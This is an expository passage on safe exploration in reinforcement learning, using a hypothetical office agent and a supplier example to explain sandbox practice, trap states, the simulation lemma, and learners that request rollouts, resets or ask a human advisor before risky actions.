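A sandbox can also protect the office agent without undoing anything in the outside world, if the operators let it make its mistakes on a simulated customer. Suppose the simulated customer in the supplier example applies the same rule as the real one. The agent sends an offer through service A and loses the simulated customer. The operators then restore the snapshot, which this time includes the customer. The agent has kept its notes, so it sends its first real offer through service B and loses no real reward.

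Resetting the sandbox fully restores the simulation, but not the real world. The agent takes only knowledge into deployment, so its protection depends on how much practice it needs to find a trap and how closely the sandbox matches the real world.

### Finding traps by sampling

*Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs* (Zurek and Chen, 2024) studies a learner with a generative model, which lets it sample the next state for any state and action it chooses. The environment may contain several closed regions with different best average rewards, so it may contain traps. Rewards during practice do not count. The learner only has to produce a policy whose long-run average reward is within ε of the best possible from every starting state.

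The number of samples it needs depends on the bias span sp(h*), which measures the temporary loss of reward from being in a bad state, and on a new quantity B, the transient time. Under a fixed policy, the learner eventually leaves some states for good and keeps returning to others. B is the longest expected time before the learner first enters a state it will keep returning to, over all starting states and all policies that assign one action to each state.

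A small example from the paper shows why the span is not enough. One action leads to a state that gives a reward of 0.5 forever. The other gives a reward of 1, but each use has a 1/T chance of leading to a state with reward 0 and no exit. The best policy takes the first action. The span is 0, because the only differences in reward are permanent, while B equals T. With T = 1,000, a learner that samples the risky action 1,000 times still has a 37% chance of never seeing the trap, in which case the action looks twice as good as the safe one. Planning over too short a horizon leads to the same mistake, because the risky action does earn more over periods much shorter than T.

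Zurek and Chen's algorithm samples every action in every state equally often and builds a model from the observed frequencies. It then computes the best policy for that model, with a discount factor close enough to 1 for slow traps to matter. Up to logarithms, it needs on the order of

SA(B + sp(h*))/ε²

samples, and no algorithm can do better in the worst case. For 20 states, 4 actions, B + sp(h*) = 20 and ε = 0.01, this is 16 million samples, ignoring constants. If a trap takes 1,000 steps to close instead, it is about 800 million.

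The operators have to supply an upper bound on B + sp(h*), and practice may not provide one. For any n, Zurek and Chen construct two MDPs, one with a span of 1 and the other with an arbitrarily large span, that nobody can reliably tell apart from n samples of each state-action pair. Most sandboxes give the agent less access than a generative model does, because a snapshot can return the agent only to states it has already reached.

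A policy within ε of the best may still enter a trap with small probability. In the supplier example, a policy that uses the wrong service on the first day with probability 1% has an expected long-run average of 0.99 units a day. A policy that never risks losing the customer but wastes 0.01 units every day has the same average. This comparison has no published source. Operators who care more about losing the customer than about small daily waste need a separate limit on the probability of entering a trap.

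### When the sandbox is slightly wrong

These results assume that the samples come from the true environment, which a sandbox only approximates. The simulation lemma bounds the effect of this approximation. Kearns and Singh proved the original version in 2002. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives a version with exact constants.

Suppose that for every state and policy, the expected reward in the sandbox differs from the real one by at most ε_r. Suppose also that the absolute differences between the sandbox's and the world's next-state probabilities add up to at most ε_p. For any policy, the expected total rewards over H steps in the sandbox and in the world then differ by at most

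ε_r · H + ε_p · H(H − 1)/4.

The loss from reward errors grows in proportion to H, while the loss from transition errors grows with H². At each step, the sandbox sends the agent to the wrong state with probability at most ε_p/2. An error at step i can affect all H − i remaining rewards, and summing these effects over the run gives the second term. The loss from a leaky sandbox grows with the square of the number of episodes for the same reason.

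This bound counts some errors twice, because a run that has already gone wrong cannot go wrong again. Lobel and Parr avoid this by tracking how much the two distributions over states still overlap. After t steps, the overlap is at least (1 − ε_p/2)^t, which leads to the tighter bound

H − (1 − ε_r) · (2/ε_p) · [1 − (1 − ε_p/2)^H].

To prove that no better bound is possible, the paper constructs two environments that differ by exactly this amount. In one, the agent stays in a good state forever, while in the other it moves with probability ε_p/2 per step to a state with reward 0 and no exit. Leaving out a trap is therefore the worst kind of error in a simulation.

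For the office agent, suppose each message to the simulated customer earns 1 unit and this customer never leaves. Each message to the real customer also earns 1 unit, but the customer then has a 1 in 2,000 chance of leaving for good. The reward error is 0 and ε_p is 0.001. The tighter bound then equals the amount by which the sandbox overstates the agent's earnings.

| Messages H | Overstatement by the original bound, at most | Actual overstatement | Share of the simulated earnings |
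|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 250 | 213 | 21% |
| 10,000 | 25,000 | 8,013 | 80% |

A test of 100 messages would usually miss the problem, because the real customer stays through all of them 95% of the time. The original bound guarantees an error of at most 10 units over 1,000 messages only if the sandbox sends the agent to the wrong place at most about once in 50,000 steps.

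The loss can be twice as large if the operators use the sandbox to choose a policy, because the sandbox estimates may be too high for the policy they choose and too low for the best one. Over 1,000 messages with ε_p = 0.001, the chosen policy may therefore earn up to about 426 units less than the best one.

The lemma requires the error to be small in every state, but operators can usually measure only an average error on recorded interactions. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a second version that uses such an average and adds a term for how far the policy under evaluation departs from the policy that collected the data. For example, a simulated customer may match years of emails from polite employees and still react unrealistically to an agent that has learned to sell aggressively.

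If the sandbox leaves out the customer's rule in the supplier example, its error becomes large. The simulated customer accepts both services, while the real one permanently removes the company after a single wrong offer. For that offer, the sandbox is always wrong about both the reward and the next state. Under the bound, the agent could then lose all 250 units over 250 days.

### Worlds that look the same from inside

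If a sandbox omits the real customer's rule, no amount of practice in it can reveal that rule. The following proof has no published source. Suppose the customer permits either only service A or only service B, and the agent first practises for N steps in a sandbox that works the same way in both cases. At each step, the probability of the agent's next action depends on its history, and the probability of the sandbox's response depends on how the engineers built it. Neither depends on the customer's rule. Multiplying these probabilities over all N steps shows that each possible practice history has the same probability under either rule.

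The agent chooses its first real service based on this history and perhaps a random draw, so it chooses A with the same probability in both worlds. As in the original example, its regret over K days is at least K/2 in the worse world. This holds for every N and every learning algorithm.

Engineers often create this situation when they replace an outside service with a stub, a small program that returns fixed answers. Suppose a payment stub confirms every request immediately, while the real bank sometimes takes an hour. One bank might treat a repeated request as fraud and close the account. Another might drop any request that the sender doesn't repeat, so that a supplier goes unpaid and cancels its contract. The stub behaves the same way whichever bank the company uses and never replies late, so even a large number of successful test payments gives the agent no evidence about whether to repeat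 a request.

A simulated recipient reacts to the agent, but it may react incorrectly. Suppose the engineers guess which service the customer permits and are right with probability 90%, whichever rule is true. The agent can learn their guess perfectly, but more practice won't reveal whether the guess is correct, because every run uses the same one.

The proof extends to such cases by a standard method from statistics, known as Le Cam's two-point method. Let d be the largest difference between the two worlds in the probability of any event during practice. Let p_B be the probability that the agent first chooses A when the customer permits only B, and p_A the same probability when the customer permits only A. The regrets in the two worlds are at least p_B · K and (1 − p_A)K. Since p_A − p_B is at most d, the regrets add up to at least (1 − d)K, and the larger is at least

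(1 − d)K/2.

If the sandbox is the same in both worlds, d is 0 and the bound is K/2 again. With the engineers' guess, d is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the agent's regret in the worse world is at least 25 units over 250 days. An agent that trusts the guess matches this bound on average. But practice with a wrong simulation can be worse than no practice, because when the guess is wrong, the agent loses all 250 units, twice the average loss from tossing a coin.

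Kosoy cites this gap between simulation and reality as a reason to study learners with advisors. She is concerned with tasks such as surgery or controlling a spacecraft, where a fatal mistake is unacceptable and a simulation may miss some details of the physical world.

Practice in a sandbox can still narrow the problem, because the agent can learn to use its own machine and to recognise which of its actions send something outside. If only five of its 200 routine actions do so, it needs information from elsewhere about only those five.

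### Requesting a trial run

Outside information helps in the last formula by increasing d, so it has to depend on the real customer. A copy of the customer's purchasing rules would settle the matter at once. If no such document exists, someone can try the uncertain action.

In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*, the learner can specify a policy and request a rollout, a trial run that gives it information about that policy, only when it needs one. For a large class of MDPs with several closed regions, the paper proves a bound of order √T on what it calls active regret, while the learner requests on the order of log T transitions. Before constants, that is about 14 transitions over a million steps and 28 over a trillion. In grid-world experiments, the algorithm did better than UCRL and R-Max, another standard algorithm that explores optimistically.

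Plaut and colleagues point out that this result requires a finite number of states and that the regret bound grows in proportion to that number. The bound also contains a parameter γ* that depends on the environment, so it does not give the same guarantee for every environment in the class.

Even a few requests can be harmful, because a single transition can lead into a trap. Rollouts in a sandbox that is the same in both worlds give the agent no information about the customer, so the lower bound of K/2 still applies. If the rollouts instead take place with the agent's only customer, the agent faces the original choice on the first rollout.

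Practice runs help if they take place somewhere that resembles the real situation but where damage matters less. For example, an employee could first send one offer through service A to a small customer that has the same purchasing rules as a large one. The company learns how to treat the large customer but risks losing the small one. This is a canary release with a single user. Regret measured only on the agent's dealings with the large customer would leave out any loss of the small one.

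### Requesting a reset

A learner can also explore by itself and call for help once it is stuck. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) presents such a method, called PAINT, for simulated robots. A person resets the environment when the robot asks and labels some of the states it has visited as reversible or irreversible. The robot uses these labels to train a classifier that predicts which states are irreversible. It learns to avoid these states because PAINT gives them a lower reward than any the task can give.

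Labeling takes little work because once the robot enters an irreversible state, every later state up to the reset is irreversible too. The person can find the first irreversible state by checking the middle of the recording, then the middle of the half that contains the change, and so on. For a recording of 10,000 steps, this takes about 14 labels. On difficult tasks that involved moving objects, PAINT needed around 100 resets in 3 million steps, up to 15 times fewer than earlier methods.

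Errors in the classifier matter more the further ahead the robot plans. If the classifier's estimate is off by at most δ in every state, Xie and colleagues prove that the resulting policy loses at most

2δ(R_max − R_min + ε)/(1 − γ)²

in discounted reward, where R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards in the task and ε is the extra penalty. As in the simulation lemma, the error counts with the square of the planning horizon. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and a negligible penalty, the bound is 20,000δ. The robot can earn at most 100 units, so to guarantee a loss of at most 1 unit, δ must be 0.00005 or less.

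Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the robot will inevitably enter irreversible states while it explores. That is acceptable when someone can put a fallen object back on the table. The office agent could practise this way with a simulated customer. With a real customer, it would call for help only after losing them, when nobody could reset the situation.

### Asking before acting

The agent has to ask before it acts if it is to avoid the first fatal mistake. Kosoy's algorithm starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and how an advisor who never enters traps behaves in it. The agent draws a hypothesis by Thompson sampling and plans to follow the best policy for it. Before each action, the agent checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis it still considers plausible. If so, the action is safe whichever of them is true. Otherwise,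 the agent delegates the decision and watches what the advisor does.

In the supplier example, the advisor never uses service A under one hypothesis and never uses service B under the other. The agent therefore delegates the first offer to the advisor. If the advisor uses B, the agent can rule out the second hypothesis and use B from then on, without having taken any risk. If the advisor phones the customer nine times out of ten and otherwise uses the right service, the agent needs ten delegations on average to learn which service is right.

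Kosoy measures regret with a discount factor γ, which makes the learner plan about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. The regret is of order (1 − γ)^(−3/4), and the number of delegations is about (1 − γ)^(−1/4). For a horizon of 10,000 steps, these expressions give 1,000 units of regret and 10 delegations. For 100 million steps, they give a million units and 100 delegations, so the regret per step falls from 0.1 to 0.01. These figures leave out factors that grow roughly as N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses.

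Plaut and colleagues' learner does not require a list of hypotheses or a finite number of states. It can query a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current state. The method assumes that the mentor's action is also a good guide in similar states, and less reliable the more the states differ. The learner mostly follows an ordinary learning algorithm and queries the mentor when a situation is unlike any it has seen. Both its regret and its number of queries are sublinear in T, without resets and in environments with traps.

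If it takes n features to describe a state, the regret bound over T steps is of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants, the bound for a million steps is 0.03 per step with one feature, 0.32 with five and 0.53 with ten. With ten features, it falls to 0.1 per step only after 10²² steps. The result shows that a learner can become both safe and self-sufficient in principle, but it gives little assurance for an agent that must track many details about each customer.

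The bound also measures regret relative to the mentor, who may be wrong. If an employee guesses which service the customer permits, the agent's choice is as uncertain as it was without a mentor. An agent that copies a wrong guess has no regret relative to the employee but still loses the customer.

Even a mentor who knows every rule can't help if the agent fails to ask. Suppose two customers look alike in the agent's records but permit different services. The agent asks about the first and applies the answer to the second because the situation seems familiar. (This example has no published source.) The guarantee holds only if the agent's similarity measure separates the two customers, so someone must have recorded the difference between them before the agent writes to the second.
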